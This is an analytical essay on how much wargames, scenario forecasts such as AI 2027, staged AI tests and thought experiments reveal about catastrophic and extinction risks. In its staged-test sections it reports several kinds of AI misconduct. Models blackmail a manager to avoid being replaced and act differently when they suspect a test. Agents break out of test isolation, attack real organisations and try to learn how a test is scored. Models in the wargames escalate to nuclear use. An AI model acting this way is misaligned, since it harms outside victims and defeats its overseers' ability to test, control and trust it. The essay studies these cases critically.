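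The players did at least pay attention. In an online version, 97.5% of players correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who took a survey with the same content. But a person can understand an imagined war without feeling anything like the fear that a real one would cause.

### What can carry over from a game

The frequency of nuclear use varies enormously between games:

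| Exercise | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND social scientists | Specialists and diplomats | None in 4 games |
| MIT | Mainly officials and experts | 2 of 26 games |
| International Crisis Wargame, second scenario | Mostly professionals, some students | 9% of teams |
| SIGNAL | Laboratory participants and online workers | About 73% of games |

Some variation is natural because these exercises imagined different crises. But the range is too wide for the frequency in any one exercise to serve as an estimate for real governments. That frequency depends heavily on what the designers allowed and rewarded.

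A difference between two groups who play the same game is better evidence, because the lack of real stakes affects both groups and so cannot easily explain why one used nuclear weapons more. The size of the difference may still not be the same in a real crisis. The smaller weapons had a large effect in the survey and hardly any in SIGNAL, although the same researchers designed both.

The risk of human extinction from nuclear war depends less on whether somebody uses one nuclear weapon than on whether the war then escalates to the use of thousands. Wargames provide little evidence about this because, as Reddie and Goldblum note, many traditional ones end as soon as somebody uses a nuclear weapon. Nuclear winter modellers therefore still have to assume the size of the war.

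### Games about hazards with no precedent

Later events tested some exercises, such as the SIGMA games about Vietnam and several about pandemics. Games about artificial intelligence far more capable than today's can't yet be tested this way. A well-known example is Intelligence Rising, a role-play in which the players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. Researchers turned it from a free-form exercise into a tabletop game in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

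*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the reflections of the people who ran 43 games. They reported that races to develop AI were destabilising, that players often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and that cybersecurity could decide who was ahead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

The designers had to decide how quickly AI would improve and what harm it could do, and no player knew enough to correct them. If AI kills everyone in a game like this, it is because a rule or a facilitator allowed it, so the ending is not evidence that real AI could do the same. The 43 games used the same core rules, so playing another hundred would not test the designers' assumptions either, just as running more climate models cannot test a soot estimate that they all share.

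The players' behavior is somewhat better evidence than the behavior of the technology in the game, because people have competed over dangerous technologies before and historians can compare the game's broken agreements with real ones. But there was no control group, and the people who reported the patterns had also guided the games. The game also changed over the years. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of ways to govern AI, which may have prompted players to try policies they would not have thought of themselves.

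### Language models as players

Human players are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers have replaced them with language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), which can play at any hour.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models tested. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they were asked to write out a discussion between team members or only state the team's actions. In these discussions, the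 imaginary team members hardly responded to one another, and telling the model about their backgrounds did not make it imitate such people properly.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

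Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, or took more extreme action in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents raised a less extreme move by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

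GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

These results are a poor guide to human leaders. The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than the professionals at MIT or in the International Crisis Wargame, though the games were not the same. A model may treat a wargame only as a game to win, or imitate the strategists and novelists whose writing it was trained on. Payne thinks such simulations can be a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. But nobody has observed human reasoning in nuclear crises often enough to do this.

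Payne's games are more useful as evidence about AI systems, since governments might consult one in a crisis. The model in the game is then no longer a stand-in for somebody else, although the crisis is still imaginary. Researchers can also run thousands of such games cheaply. This would show very precisely how one model behaves in one invented situation, but not whether it would behave the same way in a real one.

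### Finding what nobody had thought of

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop crisis games for American officials, observed that no one, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. An analyst who writes a plan alone can prepare only for the responses he has thought of, but his opponents in a wargame may respond in ways he hadn't considered.

Many defenders of wargames therefore say that games are for discovering surprises, not for estimating probabilities. Emery reports that Herbert Goldhamer, who helped design the social scientists' game at RAND, similarly wanted it to clarify issues through discussion and did not expect it to test strategies efficiently.

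The best argument for wargames is that a single game can reveal a possibility planners had not considered. In the International Crisis Wargame, one team gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons if an enemy successfully hacked its command system, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. A planner who had assumed that only a nuclear attack could set off a nuclear reply would learn of a new risk from that one decision, without knowing what share of teams did the same. In the social scientists' game, the Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy, and the American and European players began to doubt their whole plan for defending Europe.

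A surprise in a game is only a hypothesis about the real world, and someone has to test it by other means. The planner would need to find out whether real governments could hand over launch authority in this way and whether any has considered it.

Players may find it hard to be so detached. Schelling recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real", according to Schneider and colleagues. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games at MIT, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream. This absorption may lead players to make decisions more as real leaders would, but it may also leave them more convinced that the crisis could happen, even though the designers invented it.

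Schelling's limit also applies to groups. A wargame draws on more people's imaginations, but nobody can make a move that none of the players thinks of, and the designers may have left out something important. Emery points out that neither of RAND's games allowed for a nuclear accident. The social scientists had a committee to add events outside any government's control, but it never gave the players a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983.

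## Exercises, scenarios and staged tests that events later checked

Nobody can compare an exercise about human extinction with the real event, but some exercises imagined wars, epidemics or technologies that later came about, so we can see how well the method worked on less extreme cases. An exercise can succeed by anticipating a situation or by revealing what would happen in it. A fire drill can reveal a locked exit even if there is never a fire.

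### The SIGMA games and the Vietnam War

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten wargames, called SIGMA, about the conflict in Southeast Asia. The two best known took place in April and September 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. The April game had three teams of about 15 people. One played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the third played China. A control team of experts decided the result of each move.

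The April game ended in stalemate. The CIA officer Harold Ford, who watched it, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that by the end North Vietnam had suffered heavy bombing but was still increasing its pressure on the South. The American team could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. Higher-ranking officials played in September, with a similar result.

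The real war went much the same way. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a discussion of the games by historians, the players expected a bombing campaign to begin in early spring 1965, and it began on 2 March. American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February in the games and on 8 March in the war. The games also included more than 500,000 American troops and huge protests at home, both of which later happened.

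The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Ford reports that officials at a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had already agreed that air attacks were inevitable, probably starting early in 1965. Officials who played a game that month and started bombing in the spring were following their own plans. North Vietnam's response is a better test, because American officials disagreed about it and could not control it.

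The games were right about that response, but the forecast did not come from them. In March 1964 a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department had concluded, without a wargame, that North Vietnam would escalate if it was bombed. Intelligence officers then played in the April game. The control team had to decide how much damage the bombing did and how the American public reacted. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the Hoover discussion and designed the International Crisis Wargame, thinks the games were accurate largely because the control team guessed correctly, and adds that a hundred more runs might have produced very different endings.

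Luck alone probably doesn't explain the games' accuracy. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games kept reaching the same conclusion although the players, rules and scenarios changed. In 1962, two years before the decisions about bombing, the team playing the communist side said it meant to win "even though it might take years". But the organisers drew on much the same expert opinion each time, so the ten games were not independent tests. The simplest explanation is that the experts understood North Vietnam well and the games reflected their knowledge.

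The games also left out important possibilities. The historian Mark Moyar objects that they mostly tested gradual bombing, and should also have tested much heavier bombing and an invasion of the North. He argues that heavy bombing is what finally made North Vietnam agree to peace in 1972. Other historians may dispute this, but the games can't be used to refute it, because nobody played that option. Most of the games were also based on the domino theory, which held that losing South Vietnam would lead to communist rule across the region. Players who start from that assumption will find it very hard to choose withdrawal.

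Schneider and Ganz report that some players became less confident that bombing would work, including John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, a senior State Department official. Ball later asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. Another player, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that somebody had rigged the game. Two CIA officers who had played made nearly the opposite complaint, telling their director that players had too easily assumed that attacks on the North would weaken the insurgency.

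Ford saw no sign that the April game affected planning, and the eventual air war somewhat resembled the American team's unsuccessful strategy. It is not clear whether the president knew the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went further than his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, but Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). Johnson admitted that his own group could not suggest a strategy that would have prevented a communist victory.

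By the summer of 1965 the games were being held too late to influence the decision to send more troops. The organisers of the July game had arranged several hours of discussion with senior officials, who cut it to 30 minutes. President Johnson announced a large increase in troops on 28 July, while the game was still going on.

### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Governments and universities ran several pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19. In October 2016 British ministers and officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus. During 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which tourists brought a disease home from China. On 18 October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation.

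| Exercise | Imagined disease | Imagined deaths | Deaths from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | H2N2 influenza | 200,000 to 400,000 in the UK | About 235,000 in the UK by the end of 2023 |
| Crimson Contagion | H7N9 influenza | 586,000 in the US | More than 1.1 million in the US |
| Event 201 | A new coronavirus | 65 million worldwide in 18 months | About 15 million worldwide in 2020 and 2021 |

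The imagined death tolls are weak evidence of foresight, because the designers chose them to make the exercise demanding. Event 201's coronavirus was a sensible guess, since two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks. The scenario was similar enough to COVID-19 that conspiracy theorists accused the organisers of planning the pandemic, and in January 2020 Johns Hopkins explained that the exercise was not a prediction. The players discussed false rumours and the collapse of travel, both of which became real problems. The designers had ruled out a vaccine in the first year, but Britain approved one in December 2020.

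The exercises were better at finding weaknesses in the response. American officials in Crimson Contagion were unsure which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get equipment. The report on Cygnus warned that the UK could not yet cope with a severe nationwide pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. These findings were useful even though the imagined disease was influenza, because a hospital short of masks and staff for influenza will also be short of them for Covid.

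Cygnus was much less useful for deciding how to stop a disease from spreading. The exercise opened in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so its players could practise coping with large numbers of sick people but not keeping those numbers small. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found the same gap in the UK's whole strategy. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), it found that the governments of the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic, concentrating on influenza and on handling its effects instead of preventing its spread.

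British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016. Exercise Alice imagined an outbreak of MERS, and participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but their discussion did not lead to a large testing system. The inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) examined what happened instead. Scientists had an effective test by the middle of January 2020, but for several months there was no widespread system for using it, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had much lower death rates in the first six months of the pandemic.

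By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Scotland had done more, with eight still incomplete when COVID-19 arrived, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* One reason for the delay was that planning for a possible "no-deal" Brexit took people away from pandemic work in 2018 and 2019, as The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports. American officials had hardly any time to act on Crimson Contagion, which ended only a few months before the pandemic.

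The inquiry recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves (Scottish Government 2026). The first exercise after this recommendation, Exercise Pegasus, took place on three days in September and October 2025, with thousands of participants. Its scenario was a pandemic caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can cause meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus began with the emergence of the disease and included an attempt to contain it. The organisers planned a further phase on recovery for 2026.

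The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) claims that the lessons of Pegasus will apply to a range of diseases, although the exercise used only one. This is likely to be true of lessons about who makes decisions and how quickly laboratories can expand, but less likely for lessons about containment, which depends on details such as whether people spread the virus before they feel ill. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the influenza plan of 2011, already draws on some early findings, and a full report is due in winter 2026. Nobody can yet tell whether the changes will work better than those that followed Cygnus.

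### The scenario AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes the next few years as a dated sequence of imagined events, whereas most exercises focus on one crisis. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI before founding a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. To prepare the scenario, the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

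The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its systems can do the work of the best human programmers, and by the end of that year they surpass people at almost everything. The story has two endings. In one, the United States slows down and keeps control of its AI. In the other, it races China, and in 2030 an AI kills humanity with biological weapons so that it can use the planet for its own purposes.

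Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not claim that events would follow these dates exactly, and some of them already thought 2027 was too early. But the dates made the scenario possible to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's first year with actual events and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI systems solving 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best reached about 75% that summer. The group thought its descriptions of how people would use AI had held up better than its numbers. Programming agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did become common.

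The scenario predicted superhuman programming 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This calculation is rough because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The delay will shrink if that feedback is stronger than expected and be much longer than a year if it is weaker.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their estimates earlier, with Kokotajlo's central estimate going from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of task AI systems could complete seemed to be doubling every four to four and a half months. People should revise forecasts when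 they get new evidence, but revisions of more than a year within a few months suggest that the evidence does not determine the date very closely.

Critics have attacked the calculations behind the scenario. A physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that one of the main curves would reach extreme abilities soon, almost regardless of where AI started. In that curve, each doubling in the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

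6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so the curve becomes infinite after five years, whether AI systems can do one-minute or one-hour tasks today. The curve may still be a fair description of the near future, but its choice did much of the work that readers might have credited to the data. Other critics accept fast progress and question the ending. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story lets the AI's weapons improve enormously but gives people few of the defences that the same technology would provide.

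The first year of a scenario is the easiest part to get right. Much of it extends trends already under way, which someone with no opinion about extinction could have done equally well. The ending depends on what goals advanced AI systems would have, whether people would notice in time and whether anything could stop the systems. Programming scores from 2025 hardly test any of that, so a first year that went roughly as described is little reason to think the ending likely. The amount of detail makes it easy for readers to draw that conclusion anyway, for reasons psychologists have studied in other kinds of stories.

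JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. But it is hard to trace any particular policy to it, because many others were giving governments similar warnings.

### Staged tests of AI systems

The best-known test of real AI systems in an invented situation is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested 16 models from several companies. Each model worked at a fictional company, where it could read and send emails. In one version, the model learned that a manager planned to replace it that day and was having an affair.

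Many of the models tried to blackmail the manager, and several leading models did so in roughly 80% to 96% of runs. When the researchers varied the situation, models hardly ever resorted to blackmail if nobody threatened to replace them and the company's goals matched their own. This comparison is more informative than the percentages because it shows which features of the situation mattered. In a more extreme version, many models took an action that would have let the manager die. Anthropic called that version extremely contrived and said it knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

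The researchers had deliberately made alternatives to blackmail difficult. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model is capable of an action, just as engineers load a beam until it breaks. But it means that the 96% blackmail rate applies only to one model in one invented office, and changing a few emails could raise or lower it greatly.

Another objection is that a model may recognise the test. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the manager in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, staged tests will make them look safer than they are. However, the researchers did not choose which runs the model would find believable, so some other difference between those runs may explain part of the gap. A model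 could also treat an obviously artificial story as fiction and act out the crime that the plot seems to lead to, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real conversations. The best model told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but models keep getting better at noticing small mistakes.

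In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the standards of evidence in this whole field, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and her trainers took this as an invented name. She may have been signing the water and then the bird. Another team later studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of his signs copied those his trainers had just made.

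Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They think researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, and describe models with words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory to justify them. They still regard scheming as worth studying. Their criticism applies only partly to *Agentic Misalignment*, which compared many versions of its scenario, but it does apply to the common retelling of the study as a story about a machine that was afraid to die.

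In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

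Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests took place in April. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped its outside security tests while it improved its precautions. The companies acted on these events much faster than British officials had acted on Cygnus, although it took real victims to make them act.

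The incidents confirm the general claim, supported by earlier staged tests, that AI agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for and that the harm can reach people outside the test. The incidents do not confirm the particular story in *Agentic Misalignment*, because METR did not find that the agents were trying to avoid replacement. They also leave some doubt about how the agents understood their situation. Developers would need different remedies for an agent that mistakes a real network for a simulated one and an agent that knows the network is real and attacks it anyway.

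Rates from simulated and live settings are not comparable. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) in The Next Web. The institute had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards for this test. An older model did the same in 6.3% of runs. The two figures can be compared if the conditions were the same. Neither measures how likely a released model is to attack somebody during ordinary work, where the tasks are different and the safeguards are on.

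Live incidents are hard to turn into a rate, because there is no obvious number of runs to divide by and an incident is counted only if somebody notices it. Three breaches in 1,000 runs would mean something very different from three in 10 million. Of OpenAI's 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) took part in the attack, but the agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. The attack is therefore closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of separate agents.

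### The exercises people forget

People tend to remember exercises that came true and seldom cite those that prepared officers for wars that never took place. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that the US Naval War College had rehearsed the Pacific war so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks surprised him. Many defences of wargaming cite his remark, including the Hoover Institution's introduction to SIGMA.

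The researchers who ran Event 201 and their forerunners had held three other well-known exercises. Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005) simulated smallpox attacks by terrorists, and Clade X (2018) simulated an attack with an engineered virus. None of these attacks has happened. Counting Event 201, one of the four exercises closely matched a later event, which is still respectable, but this list includes only exercises that became famous.

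SIGMA was also part of a much larger programme. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, the Pentagon usually held three or four games for senior officials each year. That would make about 20 between 1962 and 1967, on crises around the world. If each of 20 exercises had a 5% chance of closely matching a later event by luck, there would be a 64% chance of at least one match. Someone who heard about only that exercise would learn very little about the method.

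The table compares luck with foresight, assuming that foresight would raise each exercise's chance of a close match from 5% to 20%.

| What is known about the 20 exercises | Probability with luck | Probability with foresight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one matched | 64% | 99% | 1.5 to 1 for foresight |
| Exactly one matched | 38% | 5.8% | 6.5 to 1 for luck |
| Exactly four matched | 1.3% | 22% | 16 to 1 for foresight |

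The same striking match can thus count slightly for a method or considerably against it, depending on the other 19 cases. Calculating a hit rate requires a list of all the exercises and a rule for what counts as a match. The rule should come before the events, because almost any long report will contain something that later seems prophetic.

Such a list would be hard to compile. Governments keep many exercises secret, and Schneider says in an interview with the Hoover Institution that recent military reports are often polished summaries for the organisation that paid for the game, with embarrassing remarks left out. The Hoover archive of wargames helps, but it contains only records that someone chose to keep and later released. For AI, the equivalent would be a register where developers enter tests before running them, including tests that turn out to find nothing alarming.

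Selection can also hide an exercise's success. If British officials had bought more equipment and built a testing system after Exercise Cygnus in 2016, COVID-19 might have killed fewer people, and the exercise's warning might now look exaggerated. Most exercises produce predictions about what will happen if a crisis comes and nobody prepares. When people do prepare, or the crisis doesn't come, events neither confirm nor refute the prediction. A fair hit rate would exclude such cases rather than count them as failures.

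### From survivable events to extinction

These successes relied mostly on precedents. Intelligence officers could study how North Vietnam's leaders had fought France, and pandemic planners could study SARS, MERS and centuries of influenza. Designers of an extinction exercise have similar precedents for the early stages, such as a laboratory leak or the first weeks of a war, but not for the last ones. A good record with wars and epidemics therefore gives us more reason to believe the opening of an extinction scenario than its end.

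Any record of checked exercises also includes only events that someone survived. If forecasters correctly anticipated nine out of ten smaller disasters, that would not establish a 90% success rate for disasters that kill everyone, because those may need a different mechanism, such as an AI system that actively looks for survivors.

Findings about institutions probably carry over best to extinction. To stop a catastrophe before it killed everyone, officials would have to notice it, agree who was in charge and get supplies to the right place. Exercises have been fairly good at finding weaknesses in this work, and those weaknesses do not depend much on how severe the scenario becomes. SIGMA and Cygnus also suggest that leaders may learn of a weakness and not fix it. This makes an early failure of the response more plausible, but it does not show how many people would survive one.

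## What thought experiments can and cannot establish

In a thought experiment, somebody imagines a case, works out what would happen in it or how good it would be, and draws a conclusion about what is possible, probable or valuable. Unlike wargames and staged tests, it involves no real players or machines whose behaviour could surprise the designer. Writers on human extinction often use thought experiments because no event is too extreme to imagine.

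The psychologist Tania Lombrozo treats thought experiments as a standard example of learning by thinking. She quotes a question that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked in 1964: how can someone who uses only familiar data arrive at new knowledge of nature? The physicist Pierre Duhem thought nobody could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, he wanted to ban thought experiments from science, but he was almost alone in this. Most philosophers who disagree with him start from Galileo's argument about falling bodies.

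### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle held that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Galileo asked his readers to imagine a heavy cannon ball tied to a light musket ball. If Aristotle was right, the slower musket ball should hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. But the pair also weighs more than the cannon ball, so it should fall faster. It cannot do both, and Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

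In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown calls Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies perhaps the most beautiful ever devised. He points out that Galileo probably never dropped anything from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and that in air a cannon ball reaches the ground before a musket ball. The two would land together in a vacuum, but Galileo had no vacuum to test this in.

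The contradiction does not arise for real balls falling through air. Air resistance depends on a ball's area, so a ball with more weight for its area falls faster. Suppose the cannon ball is ten times as wide as the musket ball. It then has 100 times the area and 1,000 times the weight, or ten times as much weight per unit of area. Together the two balls have 1,001 units of weight and 101 of area, a ratio of about 9.9, so the pair falls slightly more slowly than the cannon ball alone even though it is heavier. Galileo was right that Aristotle's rule cannot hold for every object, but his own conclusion is false in air.

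### Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments

John Norton, who together with Beisbart argued that simulations are inferences, takes a similar view of thought experiments. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he claims that every thought experiment is an argument presented as a picture or a story. In his view, pure thought can only transform what people already know, so a thought experiment's conclusion is only as good as its premises and reasoning. A thought experiment that cannot be written out as an argument would refute him, but he knows of none.

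Galileo's can be written out like this:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
2. The two balls tied together are one body, which is heavier than the cannon ball.
3. A slow body tied to a fast one slows it down.
4. From 1 and 2, the pair falls faster than the cannon ball. From 1 and 3, it falls more slowly.
5. Therefore at least one of the first three statements is false.

The third premise comes from everyday experience, such as being slowed down by a tired dog on a lead. To get from step 5 to the claim that all bodies fall alike, Galileo also had to assume that only weight could make a difference. That assumption is false for real cannon balls, as people found out by watching things fall.

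Norton also asks how each theory of thought experiments would deal with two that contradict each other. In one of his examples, a helicopter's rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. An engineer doubles the rotor's radius, so it sweeps four times the area, and makes it turn half as fast. The air now moves at half the speed, and the rotor pushes down twice as much of it each second, so the lift is

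2m × v/2 = mv

as before. If she could repeat this forever, she would end up with an infinitely large rotor that stands still and still produces lift. But an ordinary rotor that stands still produces no lift, and doubling its size forever would not change that.

If both cases are arguments, at least one must have a false premise or a faulty step, and we can look for it. The likely fault in both is the assumption that what is true of every ordinary rotor is also true of an infinite one. Norton remarks that supporters of nearly every scientific theory, true or false, have found thought experiments in its favour. A persuasive thought experiment is therefore little evidence for a theory until somebody has checked the experiment's premises.

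### Brown's view that some give insight into laws

Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, give people new knowledge of the laws of nature through direct insight, much as some mathematicians think they can perceive that an axiom is true. His first reason is that Galileo used no new observations to get from Aristotle's theory to his own. His second is that Galileo's conclusion is not a truth of logic, because objects could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. If red things fell faster than blue ones, Galileo's method of imagining two objects tied together would reveal no contradiction, because tying two red things together does not make them redder.

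The colour example seems to count against Brown. If Galileo's argument cannot rule out a world in which red things fall faster, it cannot show that all bodies fall alike. Physicists once took seriously a less fanciful possibility, a "fifth force" that would make objects fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition. Brown leaves readers to decide whether Galileo's reasoning would rule it out. It would not, because tying two pieces of aluminium together does not change their composition. Physicists had to look for the force with instruments, and they did not find it.

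Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, notes that anyone who thinks knowledge of nature comes from experience would strongly doubt that thought alone could prove a law of nature. Norton adds the practical objection that people know roughly when their eyesight is unreliable, such as in the dark or at a distance, but have no similar signs that an insight into a law of nature is wrong.

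Brown accepts that thought experiments can mislead. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If it flew on, there was space beyond the edge, and if it bounced back, something beyond the edge had stopped it. He concluded that space must be infinite. Mathematicians later showed that a space can be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no ends. Lucretius had missed a possibility that nobody had thought of yet, and people who reason about extinction could do the same.

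### Kuhn and Gendler on changing concepts

Kuhn believed that thought experiments serve much the same purpose as real ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, they can show that nature does not fit people's expectations and suggest how to revise those expectations. Another of Galileo's thought experiments led Aristotle's followers to distinguish an object's average speed from its speed at a given instant, which they had confused.

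Tamar Szabó Gendler goes further in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), arguing that reasoning about a particular imagined case can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information could not. The list above helps show why. A stubborn follower of Aristotle could reject the second premise by saying that two balls tied together are still two bodies. This objection becomes much harder to maintain once he pictures the balls, because he has to say how tight the string must be before the two become one.

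Norton replies that ordinary arguments can change concepts too. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then showed that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both be and not be a member of itself, so mathematicians had to give up the assumption. Norton accepts that a picture can lead people to one way of resolving a contradiction, but he sees no reason why it should lead them to the correct one.

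Norton's account is the most useful for judging evidence because we can use it to decide what to check. Kuhn and Gendler better explain why people can learn from a case that contains nothing new to them. All three can agree that the information about the world came from earlier experience, which limits what readers can learn from imagining extinction. Everyone has pulled and carried things, so our expectations about two balls on a string draw on a lot of knowledge that we have never put into words. A reader's sense of what a machine far more intelligent than people would do is much weaker evidence, because nobody has lived alongside one.

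### Bostrom's calculating machine

In a thought experiment from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this because its designers mistakenly gave it the wrong goals, not because it is hostile to anyone.

In Norton's manner, the story can be divided into premises:

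| Premise | Where the evidence would have to come from |
|---|---|
| People build a machine far more intelligent than themselves | Progress in computer science |
| Solving the problem matters more to it than human lives | Studies of what real AI systems come to aim at |
| It will always benefit from more calculating equipment | Mathematics, and how people define its task |
| It can take over the solar system, and nobody can stop it | Physics, engineering and politics |
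| Everyone dies as a result | The story itself, since people are part of the solar system's matter |

Every premise except the last needs outside support. Bostrom explicitly assumes the fourth, writing "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Whether the third holds depends on the problem. A machine asked whether 91 is prime can find that it is 7 × 13 without using the whole solar system. It would need that much matter only if the problem had no end, or if it had a reason to keep checking an answer it had already found.

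Researchers have begun to get evidence about the second premise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, which makes it more believable that AI systems will sometimes pursue a narrow task by harmful means. The attack is almost no evidence for the fourth premise, because breaking into a company's computers is very far from taking over a planet.

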